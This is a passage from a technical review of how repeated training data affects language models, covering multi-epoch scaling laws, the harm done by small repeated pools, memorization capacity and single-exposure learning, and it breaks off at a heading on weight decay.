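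With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, code also reached its best loss sooner, after about three epochs instead of four. Twelve epochs of web text still beat a single one at every model size, but twelve epochs of code were worse than one by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte.

Low entropy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared repeated and unique tokens from one subject area at a time, within a larger training mix. Repeated mathematics could largely replace new mathematics. Two passes over Wikipedia did little harm, but heavier repetition raised the loss considerably. Code and medical text also did worse as repeats replaced unique data. Careful writing doesn't seem to make a source safer to repeat, either. In the T5 experiments, repeating a small sample of Wikipedia many times hurt later performance on a reading test about as much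 as repeating a small sample of ordinary web pages.

### Whether larger datasets allow more epochs

The 2023 formula uses the same constant k for every dataset, so in it ten passes multiply the value of the data by the same factor whether there are a million tokens or a trillion. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, argued that the multiplier should grow with the dataset. They called this multiplier the effective reuse rate and defined it as how many times larger a dataset would have to be for a single pass to match R passes over the original.

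The mathematical derivation is for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs and is far simpler than a language model. Suppose it trains on U noisy examples with a constant learning rate. After one pass, its error is proportional to (log U)/U. With more passes, noise in the examples still keeps the error from shrinking faster than 1/U, so repetition can reduce the error by at most a factor of about log U. While the number of passes, R, is much smaller than log U, each pass is worth nearly as much as fresh data. Once R is much larger, further passes add nothing, and the reuse rate levels off at a multiple of log U.

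This result depends on the constant learning rate. If the learning rate declines suitably, the factor of log U no longer remains after a single pass, and the reuse rate can't exceed a fixed constant however large the dataset is. The proof therefore does not apply directly to ordinary pretraining.

The paper also analyses a case slightly closer to language, in which a few features of the data are common and most are rare, as with words. Repetition helps until the learner has fully learned every feature that occurs in its data. A larger dataset contains rarer features, which in this setup are also fainter and so take more passes to learn. The reuse rate therefore levels off at a value that grows as a power of U, which is faster than logarithmic growth. In one simulation, the predicted exponent was 0.286 and the fitted exponent was 0.279.

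To test whether language models behave this way, the team trained a 300-million-parameter model for 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, again with a constant learning rate. They recorded when the reuse rate fell to three quarters of the number of epochs. On the fitted line, this happened at 5.2 epochs for 1 billion tokens, and a dataset ten times as large added fewer than two epochs. Because the model size was fixed, larger datasets also had more unique tokens per parameter, so the result agrees in direction with the measurements of Chai and Xiong.

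Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found the opposite. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and kept the effective-data formula, but let k depend on the model and the dataset:

k = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

K is a fitted constant. Both exponents are negative, so repeats lose their value sooner when there is more unique text per parameter and when the model is larger. For a model with 600 million parameters, k is about 10 with 2 unique tokens per parameter, 4 with 20 and 1.5 with 200. A varying k predicted the results of the team's runs on repeated data with errors about 30% smaller than a constant k did.

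One likely reason for the conflict is that the two teams obtained the value of a repeat differently. Chai and Xiong read it from measured losses on fresh text, while Qin and colleagues inferred it from a law fitted to all their runs. After long training, the curve of loss against fresh tokens is nearly flat, so a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in effective data. Qin and colleagues' fitted law missed their own single-epoch runs by about 4%, whereas in Chai and Xiong's measurements, four epochs and the same amount of fresh text often differ by only about 1%. When Chai and Xiong also inferred the value from a law fitted to their own grid, it showed no consistent trend with tokens per parameter, although the directly measured values for the same runs rose.

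The other reason is weight decay. Qin and colleagues searched for good values, up to 1.6, and found that heavy repetition needed the strongest weight decay, especially in small models. Chai and Xiong used none. Tuning weight decay helps most when a model has little text per parameter, which is where the untuned models did worst, so it could weaken or even reverse the upward trend. Neither team both tuned weight decay and measured fresh-text baselines directly. An experiment that did both would show how much of the conflict is real. Until then, the upward trend has better support for models without weight decay, and the question is open for well-tuned ones.

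### Where extra compute should go

A developer with more compute but no more text can enlarge the model, add epochs or do both. Muennighoff and colleagues, on thin evidence, advised adding epochs slightly faster than parameters. Chai and Xiong advise increasing both at about the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute, and stopping when the loss no longer improves. For 500 million unique tokens, their formula puts that point at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and for 1 billion, at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues advise enlarging the model and reducing the number of epochs once compute passes a certain amount.

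The last two recommendations seem to conflict, but they can apply one after the other. A developer can enlarge the model and add epochs together until about five epochs, then use any further compute for a larger model and reduce the number of epochs. Training on 500 million tokens, Lovelace and colleagues kept lowering the loss with models of up to 2.2 billion parameters, using nearly eight times the compute at the stopping point given by Chai and Xiong's formula. This doesn't contradict the formula, which covers only models with at least 5 training tokens per parameter, while the 2.2-billion-parameter model had 0.7. The formula also describes training without weight decay.

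Some of Chai and Xiong's runs favour larger models even earlier. Near 500 million unique tokens, their largest model, with 361 million parameters, reached the lowest measured loss after four epochs, whereas the formula picked a smaller model trained for longer. In their separate runs on 1 billion tokens, the best model size grew as C^0.70, where C is compute, so the best number of epochs grew only as C^0.30. Together, the 2026 results favour adding parameters over adding epochs, contrary to the 2023 advice.

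With moderate amounts of compute, how a developer splits it hardly matters. Chai and Xiong calculated that a developer who split compute as if every repeat were fresh text would lose at most 0.002 bits per byte before reaching the stopping point. The split becomes important when compute far exceeds what the text can support, as in the last row of the table of trained models, where perplexity ranged from 17.73 to 20.44.

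All of these experiments are small. Few of the models trained on repeated data had more than 1 billion parameters, and most used no more than a few billion unique tokens. Chai and Xiong used more data, training a model with 59 million parameters for two epochs on 25 billion tokens. It ended at 1.0308 bits per byte, compared with 1.0296 for training on 50 billion fresh tokens. Most of the experiments also kept the training recipe fixed. Lovelace and colleagues used one learning rate for every model size, although the best rate usually changes with size. Only Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay throughout.

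The fitted laws give very different answers for the models that developers now want to build. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 10 trillion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a z of 0.03 and a penalty for repetition of about 0.0005 bits per byte, which is too small to have been detected in their own runs. The formula of Qin and colleagues gives a k of about 0.25, so all further epochs together are worth only a quarter of one fresh pass. Qin and colleagues extrapolate from their results to suggest that four epochs suit only models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models and datasets call for fewer. The largest model in either fit was more than 150 times smaller than the 100-billion-parameter model considered here.

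## A small part of the data repeated many times

The experiments so far repeated a whole dataset equally often. In real web collections, most pages occur once, but some occur many times because filters failed to catch the copies. To study this case, researchers take 90% of the training tokens from text that the model trains on once, and the other 10% from a small pool that it trains on repeatedly. Since the share stays at 10%, a smaller pool is repeated more often. A pool with 1% of the training tokens is repeated ten times, and one with 0.01% is repeated a thousand times. (Papers on this setting count the first pass as a repeat, so "repeated 100 times" means 100 passes.) The harm is greatest at an intermediate number of passes.

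### Losing half a model to a tenth of its data

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the first controlled study of this kind, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained every model, whatever its size, on 100 billion tokens and measured the loss on held-out text. For a model with 800 million parameters, repetition did the most damage when the model saw 0.1% of the data (100 million tokens) about 100 times. It then predicted new text barely better than a model with 340 million parameters trained without repeats. Leaving out the repeated data altogether would have done much less harm.

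The team expressed such results as an effective model size, the number of parameters a clean model needs to reach the same loss. Which model sizes suffered most depended on the number of passes. With about 120 passes, models of up to 100 million parameters were almost unharmed, and the effect was strongest near 1 billion. With 1,220 passes, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like clean models 0.55 times their size, while a 1-billion-parameter model performed like a clean one 0.8 times its size. A developer who tests a data mix on a small model can therefore miss harm that appears in a larger one.

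### Double descent

The pattern resembles double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows or trains for longer. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed it in image classifiers and translation models, most clearly when some of the training labels were wrong. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it can bring the training error close to zero. Larger models and longer training raise this number. The error on new data peaks when this number roughly equals the size of the training set, so that the model can only just fit all the examples.

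Nakkiran and colleagues offered an intuitive explanation for the peak, though mathematicians have proved it only for linear models. When a model can barely fit its data, essentially only one setting of its parameters works, and forcing the model into that setting ruins whatever else it had learned. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one that still works on new examples.

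In the 2022 language models, the damage peaked where the model could only just fit the repeated pool, rather than the whole training set. The training loss on the pool approached zero at that point, so a developer can look for trouble by tracking that loss separately. When the pool made up 90% of the tokens, the held-out loss fell, rose and fell again within a single run. At 50%, the loss had a long plateau instead of a rise.

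Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the peak comes from limited capacity. A model can memorize a tiny pool using little of its capacity, and it can't memorize a large pool that it trains on only a few times. It can memorize a pool between these sizes, but only by giving up much of the capacity it would otherwise use to predict new text.

Rough arithmetic shows why training might lead a model to memorize the repeated data even if it then does worse on everything else. Suppose a clean model with 800 million parameters has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and one with 400 million has 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the pool perfectly and gets as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. That is slightly below 2.0, and training only lowers the average, so it would favour the change. The arithmetic doesn't show that memorizing the pool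 really requires that much capacity.

### Damage to copying

Repetition harmed copying more than it harmed prediction of ordinary text. To test copying, the team pasted the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row and measured the model's loss on the result. When 3% of the training tokens came from the repeated pool, the most damaging number of passes cut the effective model size by a factor of three on this test, compared with at most 1.15 on ordinary held-out text. Where the damage was greatest, some small models' loss did not fall at all from one copy of the paragraph to the next.

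Copying matters because it works on any text, including text the model has never trained on. Anthropic researchers had earlier traced it to parts of the model they named induction heads. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two such heads can work together to continue a pattern. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, the induction head, uses these records to find what followed the current token last time and makes that token more probable. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model then predicts B after the next A, even if both are random tokens.

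Hernandez and colleagues measured how strongly the attention heads picked out the right earlier token in random sequences. With 3% repeated data, the effective model size on this measure fell by 32% on average, again more than on ordinary text. The damage was easy to see in very small models. Late in the Harry Potter paragraph, after several mentions of the Potters, a clean one-layer model gave "ters" a probability above 97% once it had read "Pot". The model trained on repeated data gave it less than 4%. (A one-layer model has no true induction heads and copies by a simpler rule, but a two-layer model had similar lapses.)

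The team could not establish whether the induction heads had become weaker or other heads were interfering with them. It is also unclear how much else depends on these heads. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, but had only correlational evidence for large models.

A later experiment weakens that link. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model and excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could predict, about 32% of the total. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66%. But on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples with other countries, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for a normally trained model. So repeated data can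 badly damage copying without necessarily damaging everything a model learns from its prompt.

Some of the harm remained after fine-tuning. A model was pretrained on data in which 90% of the tokens were repeated, at the most harmful number of passes, and then fine-tuned on Python code. It did worse than a model trained on the code from scratch, as if it had 1.6 times fewer parameters.

### How a few percent of loss becomes a third of the compute

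The 2022 study gave small models far more text per parameter than large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with training lengths that grew with model size. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on an already deduplicated collection of educational web text. Most sizes were trained at several lengths, from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter, but the largest only at the standard 20. The repeated pool again supplied 10% of the tokens.

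The held-out loss again peaked at a middle number of passes. For the smallest model, the worst case was about 1,400 passes over 50,000 tokens, and for the largest, about 155 passes over 4.5 million. Training for longer hardly changed which number of passes was worst. At the peak, the loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition, with a median of 3.1%.

These percentages understate the waste. The team fitted a law to six clean runs, one at each model size:

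L = 2.365 + 664,700/C^0.317

Here C is the training compute in operations. The largest model used about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, for which the law predicts a loss of 2.93. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 2.365, which leaves a reducible part of 0.56. If repetition raises the loss by 2.6%, to about 3.0, the reducible part grows from 0.56 to 0.64, or by 13.5%. Because that part shrinks slowly with compute, a 13.5% difference corresponds to a factor of 1.135^(1/0.317), or about 1.5, in compute. A run without the repetition could have reached the same loss with 67% of the operations.

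Chudnovsky and colleagues call the missing 33% the compute-equivalent loss. In the worst case at 20 tokens per parameter, it rose from 19% for the smallest model to 33% for the largest. Dropping the pool and training only on the other 90% of the tokens would have produced a loss of roughly 10%. Most of the largest model's loss therefore came from the pool harming learning from the rest of the text, not from the operations spent on the pool.

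The exact percentages are less certain than the peak. The law has three constants fitted to six runs, and it matches those runs to within about 0.015 nats. An error of that size could put the 67% figure anywhere between about 62% and 72%. The team also trained only one model for each setting, with a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. Stronger weight decay greatly reduced the harm in the experiments that repeated whole datasets. It might do so here, but neither the team nor Hernandez and colleagues tested it.

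### The same peak in a linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues also found the peak in linear regression, a much simpler learner that predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The number depends on many inputs, but the learner has access to only m of them, so part of every example is unexplained. With independent examples, these unexplained parts tend to cancel. Copies of one example all have the same unexplained part, so they add up, and the regression fits a coincidence as if it were a pattern.

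Suppose the training set contains n unique examples and r copies each of d others. The expected extra error on new examples, as a fraction of the variance that the hidden inputs cause, is

tr[(C_u + rC_d)^−1 (C_u + r²C_d)(C_u + rC_d)^−1]

C_u and C_d are m × m matrices that summarize the visible inputs of the unique and the copied examples, with each copied example counted once, and tr is the sum of the resulting matrix's diagonal entries. The r² causes the trouble, because ten copies of one example contribute a hundred units of variance to the fit, while ten independent examples contribute ten.

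For a learner with 100 visible inputs, 9,000 unique examples and 1,000 places for copies, the formula gives approximately these values:

| Examples in the pool | Copies of each | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

A single example can distort the fit in only one of 100 directions, however many copies there are. A hundred examples with ten copies each can distort it in every direction, but only slightly. Ten examples with a hundred copies each do the most damage because they distort it strongly in several directions.

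In this example, the learner has ten times as many coefficients as the worst pool has examples, so the pool is far too small to fill it. The capacity explanation is plausible for the 800-million-parameter model in the 2022 study, where the worst pool held one token for every eight parameters and memorizing it might well have taken up a good part of the model. It is harder to apply to the smallest 2026 model, where the worst pool held one token for every 680 parameters. Storing so little text seems unlikely to use up much of the model's capacity, and the regression offers another way such a small pool could do harm.

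The regression does not fully explain how the worst case changes with model size. If the number of examples grows with the number of coefficients, the formula predicts that the size of the worst pool grows roughly in proportion to both, and that the worst number of copies stays about the same. In the language models, a tenfold increase in parameters came with a ninetyfold increase in the size of the worst pool, and the worst number of passes fell. The paper presents the regression as a toy model.

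### Would two passes harm a very large model?

The number of passes that does the most damage falls as models grow. To estimate the effect on much larger models, Hernandez and colleagues fitted two lines bounding the region where the damage was at least half its maximum. For a model with N parameters, the region runs from about 4.2 × 10^6 × N^−0.56 to 5.1 × 10^7 × N^−0.50 passes. That is about 40 to 1,800 passes for 800 million parameters, and 2 to about 120 for 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. They therefore warned that training on some text just twice could noticeably harm the largest models.

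The fixed budget of 100 billion tokens makes this prediction hard to apply. It gives the 800-million-parameter model 125 tokens per parameter, but a model of GPT-3's size only 0.6. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would train on 3.5 trillion tokens. In the 2022 runs, larger models always had less text per parameter, both in the pool and outside it, so the fitted lines combine the effects of model size and text per parameter. The authors noted that the harmful region would shift if large models trained on more text. They also expected less damage, because a model that trains longer can get past the peak.

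Other experiments show how much a fixed token budget can matter. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles into web text and looked for the number of passes over the articles that gave the lowest loss on Wikipedia. When every model trained on about 3.7 billion tokens, the best number was about 24 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 5 for one with 1.17 billion. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* also reports that the best number falls as models grow if the token budget is fixed, but that it rises slightly if the budget grows in proportion to the model. Both studies chose the best number by the loss on the kind of text they repeated, so it may not be best for other text.

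The 2026 re-test did scale the tokens with the model, and the worst number of passes still fell:

R = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^−0.96

The fixed budget therefore can't be the only reason for the trend. But this formula fails at large sizes. It gives one pass, meaning no repetition, at about 62 billion parameters, and 0.4 passes at 175 billion. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge this and, for very large models, interpret the formula as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows faster than compute rather than as an exact prediction. Even that is too strong, because in their own fit the worst pool grows as C^0.93, slightly slower than compute. It does grow faster than the number of training tokens, which rises as the square root of compute.

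The extrapolation also depends on whether embeddings are counted as parameters. They make up 85% of the smallest model and 51% of the largest. Without them, the largest model is 34 times the size of the smallest, instead of 10 times, and the exponent implied by those two models drops from about −0.95 to −0.62. Extended to 175 billion parameters, that line gives a worst case of about two passes. The team's separate fit against compute, which matches the measured peaks less closely, gives about 11. The same runs can give estimates from 0.4 to 11 passes for a model 500 times larger than any in the study.

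Text that repeats the same content in different words may also be part of the problem. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how a page and its translation would each change a model's parameters. The two changes had little in common in weak models but were more alike in more capable ones. Text that is new to a small model may therefore act more like a repeat in a large one. The team could not train models large enough to measure how much harm this does.

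Some evidence suggests that a few passes do not severely harm somewhat larger models. In the 2023 experiments on whole datasets, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on all of its text four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than with fresh text. The 2026 formula predicts that the harm to a model of that size is worst at about seven passes over a tenth of the text, and the measured peaks in harm were often broad. If so few passes harmed a model of that size as much as the worst cases harmed the small models, four passes over all the text would probably have raised the loss by more than 0.5%.

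## What repeated text leaves in a model's memory

A small set of repeated text can fill a model's capacity only if the model stores enough of it. Researchers can measure how much is stored by checking whether the model continues passages word for word, comparing its losses on seen and unseen text, or estimating how many bits of information about the text its parameters hold. The results often differ, because a model can store some information about a passage without being able to reproduce it. It can also reproduce a passage but fail to answer questions about it.

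### Extraction, loss gaps and bits

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the start of a training passage and had them continue it, choosing the most probable token at each step. They counted the passage as extractable if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched the original exactly. A model can also produce a match without memorization, by predicting well, as with a list of numbers in order. To see how often this happens, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different web collection. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them.

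Extraction gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorized, because a longer prompt might succeed where a shorter one failed. The largest model in the study, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the sampled passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

The loss gap can detect fainter traces than extraction can. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text. For some of these models, the loss alone separated seen from unseen passages almost perfectly, although no passage could be extracted. The method needs unseen text of the same kind, because otherwise one set may be easier to predict. It also stops working for the average passage as the dataset grows. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score for telling seen from unseen passages was 0.96 with about 0.8 training tokens per parameter and 0.55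 with about 7, where 0.5 means guessing. A passage that occurs hundreds of times can still stand out in a much larger dataset.

Morris and colleagues measured memorization in bits, using the fact that a model can compress any text it predicts well. If the model assigns probability p to a passage, the compressed passage takes −log₂ p bits. They defined memorization as the number of bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model that predicts this kind of text well in general. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 50 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 150 bits. The result depends on the reference model, and nobody has a perfect one for ordinary text.

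### More copies, larger models and the text in between

Carlini and colleagues tested models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte mixture of web pages, books and code. In a sample weighted towards passages with many copies, the share of passages that could be extracted rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. A model ten times larger could complete 19 percentage points more of the sample. In an unweighted random sample, even with prompts of 950 tokens, the share was only 7% for the largest model and 4% for the smallest.

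Passages that occur often on the web differ from typical text, so the effect of repetition is hard to isolate. T5 models were more likely to memorize passages with 138 to 158 copies than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because many in the first group were mostly blank space. Deduplication, which removes copies before training, allows a cleaner comparison. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the copies memorized 3.6% of passages that had fewer than 35 copies in the original data, while one trained without them memorized 1.2%. Deduplication did not reduce memorization of passages with more than about 100 copies, possibly because the filters missed some copies.

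In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on repeated passes over a whole dataset of 103 million tokens and measured how often each model's top prediction for the next token was correct. Larger models needed fewer passes to predict 90% of the training tokens correctly, even at the same learning rate. They also predicted more training tokens correctly before held-out loss began to rise, so earlier overfitting does not explain why they needed fewer passes. This measure reflects both memory and general skill, since larger models also predict new text better, but no model correctly predicts 90% of the tokens in new prose.

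The best-controlled evidence comes from *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) chose at random how often each passage occurred. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into this text up to 256 times and left others out for comparison. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, too little to cause the general damage that larger pools of repeated text do.

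The larger model again memorized after fewer copies, but the same number of copies left a weaker memory when the model trained on five times as much other text. When the team inserted the copies only in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model showed no memory of them at the end, but when they inserted them only in the last quarter, it remembered more than if the copies had been spread throughout. So the number of copies alone isn't enough to predict what a model will remember.

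Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that after ordinary pretraining, models also give slightly higher probabilities to text from later in training. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and the pattern was clear enough to identify most of them as descendants of a particular original model.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

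To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. As the team added sequences, the total a model had memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

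Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead measured how much factual information models can store. They wrote biographies of invented people, giving each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and gender. Together these facts carry 47.6 bits per person. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Most exposures reworded the fact rather than repeating the same text.

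The lower estimate is probably due to the two teams counting different things. Every token of a random sequence counts towards the 3.6 bits, while the 2 bits include only names and facts, even though the model also has to learn the sentences around them. Morris and colleagues instead attribute the lower estimate to quantization (storing parameters with fewer bits), but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the models' losses, and reducing the parameters to 8 bits hardly changed it.

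The amount of repetition also differed greatly between the models. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time. A model with 7 million parameters can hold about 35,000 sequences, and it would see each of them nearly 60,000 times in that many steps. When one of their models trained on 8 million sequences, it saw each only about 250 times and stored little more than half of its maximum. Both estimates are lower bounds, because longer or better training might store more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested the small sets of added parameters that developers often train in fine-tuning, and its figure of 2.0 bits per parameter is a lower bound for the same reason.

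At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. It needs roughly 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, to store each token of ordinary text, so it could store about 10 billion tokens word for word if it stored nothing else. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 10 billion is 0.07% of that. If a developer trained the same model for four epochs on 1 trillion unique tokens, it could store at most 1% of the text. When extra passes over a dataset this large improve a model, the improvement can't come mainly from storing the text.

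Even in Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model, which has 344 million parameters, the most harmful repeated pool would take up only about 2% of capacity, or about 5% if capacity is 1 bit per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could store all six facts about more than 300 million people. Real training text would leave much less room for facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training tokens useless text, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With a special token at the start of each useful passage, it fell only by a factor of two.

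### Reciting a text and knowing what it says

The number of bits a model stores does not measure whether it can use them. In the capacity experiments, models trained on a single wording of each biography stored nearly as many bits as models trained on varied wordings. But the same two researchers had earlier found that facts learned from a single wording were almost useless for answering questions.

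In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had one biography, with six sentences in a fixed order, and training repeated each biography 540 times. By the end, the model could predict the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people, such as where a person was born. It answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. A model five times larger also failed after 1,350 passes.

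They then varied the biographies and kept the model and training settings the same:

| Biographies for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed wording of each biography, a classifier reading its state just after the person's name identified the employer only 2% of the time. Accuracy became nearly perfect only just before the employer appeared. When the model had trained on five wordings of each biography with the sentences shuffled, accuracy was close to 100% right after the name.

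In a fixed biography, the employer always follows the birth date, birthplace, university and subject, so the model can predict it from those details without connecting it to the name, but a question supplies only the name. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, were the exception, and the model answered 33% of the questions about them correctly.

A model can sometimes use facts it has seen in only one wording. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Including several differently worded biographies of some people also improved the answers about people with only one. The researchers still advised developers to have a machine rephrase rare but important text before pretraining, because fine-tuning may come too late.

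In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested more natural text. They used a language model to write news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about invented events, and mixed these into web text at a rate of 5%. They continued training existing models on this mixture, then gave them multiple-choice questions about the events. Larger models learned the documents faster and answered more questions correctly. Training on structured fact sheets helped least, although the models had memorized most of them.

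That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because training included only about 66 fact sheets and repeated them far more often than the documents. Accuracy also rose, though by slightly less, on questions about events that the team had left out of training, so some of the improvement must have come from the style of the documents or from details that different events shared.

The Hubble models show the same gap between reciting and knowing at a larger scale. After training on 16 copies of an invented biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the biography, but much less often if it contained only the name. With many exposures, varied wordings worked better than exact copies when the prompt gave only the name. But models trained on reworded MMLU test questions failed to answer the original questions.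 Training on test questions also did little or nothing to improve answers to other questions from the same tests, and sometimes made those answers worse.

### What one exposure leaves behind

In most of these experiments, larger models needed fewer exposures to memorize a text. Howard and Whitaker (2023), of the teaching group fast.ai, suggested in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* that one exposure might be enough to leave a clear trace. They fine-tuned a model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 at the start of the second epoch and from 0.5 to below 0.2 at the start of the third, and changed little between these drops. If these are losses on a single answer, the model gave the correct answer probabilities of 45%, 61% and more than 82%.

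Howard and Whitaker first suspected that a bug in their training software caused the step-like drops in loss, but other developers had seen the same pattern with their own code. It also appeared whether developers trained all of a model's parameters or only a small added set. The two came to believe that the model was memorizing examples after seeing them once. When the second epoch begins, the model has seen every example exactly once before, so the loss drops for all of them and then stays roughly level until the third epoch.

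To test whether the model was memorizing individual examples, the researchers kept the examples in the same order and raised and then lowered the learning rate within each epoch. The rate peaked about a tenth of the way through, then gradually declined. If the model was memorizing, it should best remember the examples it saw near the peak, when training adjusted it most. In the second epoch, the training loss fell sharply when the model reached examples it had first seen at a high learning rate. It rose again near the end, on examples first seen at a low rate. General improvement at the task would not produce this pattern.

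A companion piece, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, directly compares repeated data with fresh data. A model with 7 billion parameters showed the steps when trained for three epochs on 5,000 coding examples, but not when trained once on 15,000 examples.

Howard and Whitaker suggested that pretraining leaves a model in a state from which large adjustments reliably reduce the loss, so it can learn an example after seeing it once. They did not test this explanation. They also did not compare models of different sizes, so the steps alone can't show that larger models learn more from one exposure.

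The size of a step roughly measures how much the model remembers about its training examples after working through the rest of the dataset. It does not measure whether the model has become better at answering new questions. In the run with the changing learning rate, the loss on held-out questions rose while the training loss fell sharply, because the model had become overconfident. In another run, however, accuracy on held-out questions kept improving through the third epoch even as the loss on them rose. A developer therefore needs held-out scores, as well as the training loss, to decide whether to continue.

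Later evidence also shows that a single exposure during pretraining can have a measurable effect on a model. In the Hubble experiments, inserting a test question once into 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on that question in three of the tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe earlier studies in which the probability a model assigned to a passage jumped after the first exposure and then slowly fell back. The number of exposures needed may also depend on the rest of the data. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) found that image classifiers memorized random labels in fewer passes when the dataset was larger.

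*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts more effectively than models with 1 billion, and calls this a qualitative change. But if the smaller model can learn the same facts with more repeats, the difference is one of degree. Showing a qualitative change would require finding facts that the smaller model fails to learn however many times it sees them, even when it has capacity to spare.

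## Training on a fixed corpus with no limit on compute

Most of the runs in which repetition seemed harmful used ordinary training settings, so we can't tell from them whether the limit comes from the text or the training method. To find out, Kim and colleagues at Stanford University fixed the corpus at 200 million tokens of filtered web text, put no limit on compute, and looked for the lowest held-out loss that any amount of training could reach. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that much text suits a model with 10 million parameters. Their models had 150 million to 1.4 billion, or 15 to 140 times as many.

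### Where the standard recipe stops

The team's baseline, which they call the standard recipe, follows common practice, with a weight decay of 0.1. They tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each model size. At 300 million parameters, more epochs lowered the held-out loss at first and then raised it, while training loss kept falling. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

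The lowest loss was 3.75, and extra compute could not improve on it because both more epochs and more parameters led to overfitting. The team noticed only late in the project that the largest model also had an unusual shape, with fewer and wider layers than the 600-million-parameter model. The shape can't be the main problem, since a model of the same shape became the best of the four once the team changed the weight decay.

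### Weight decay at thirty times the usual setting

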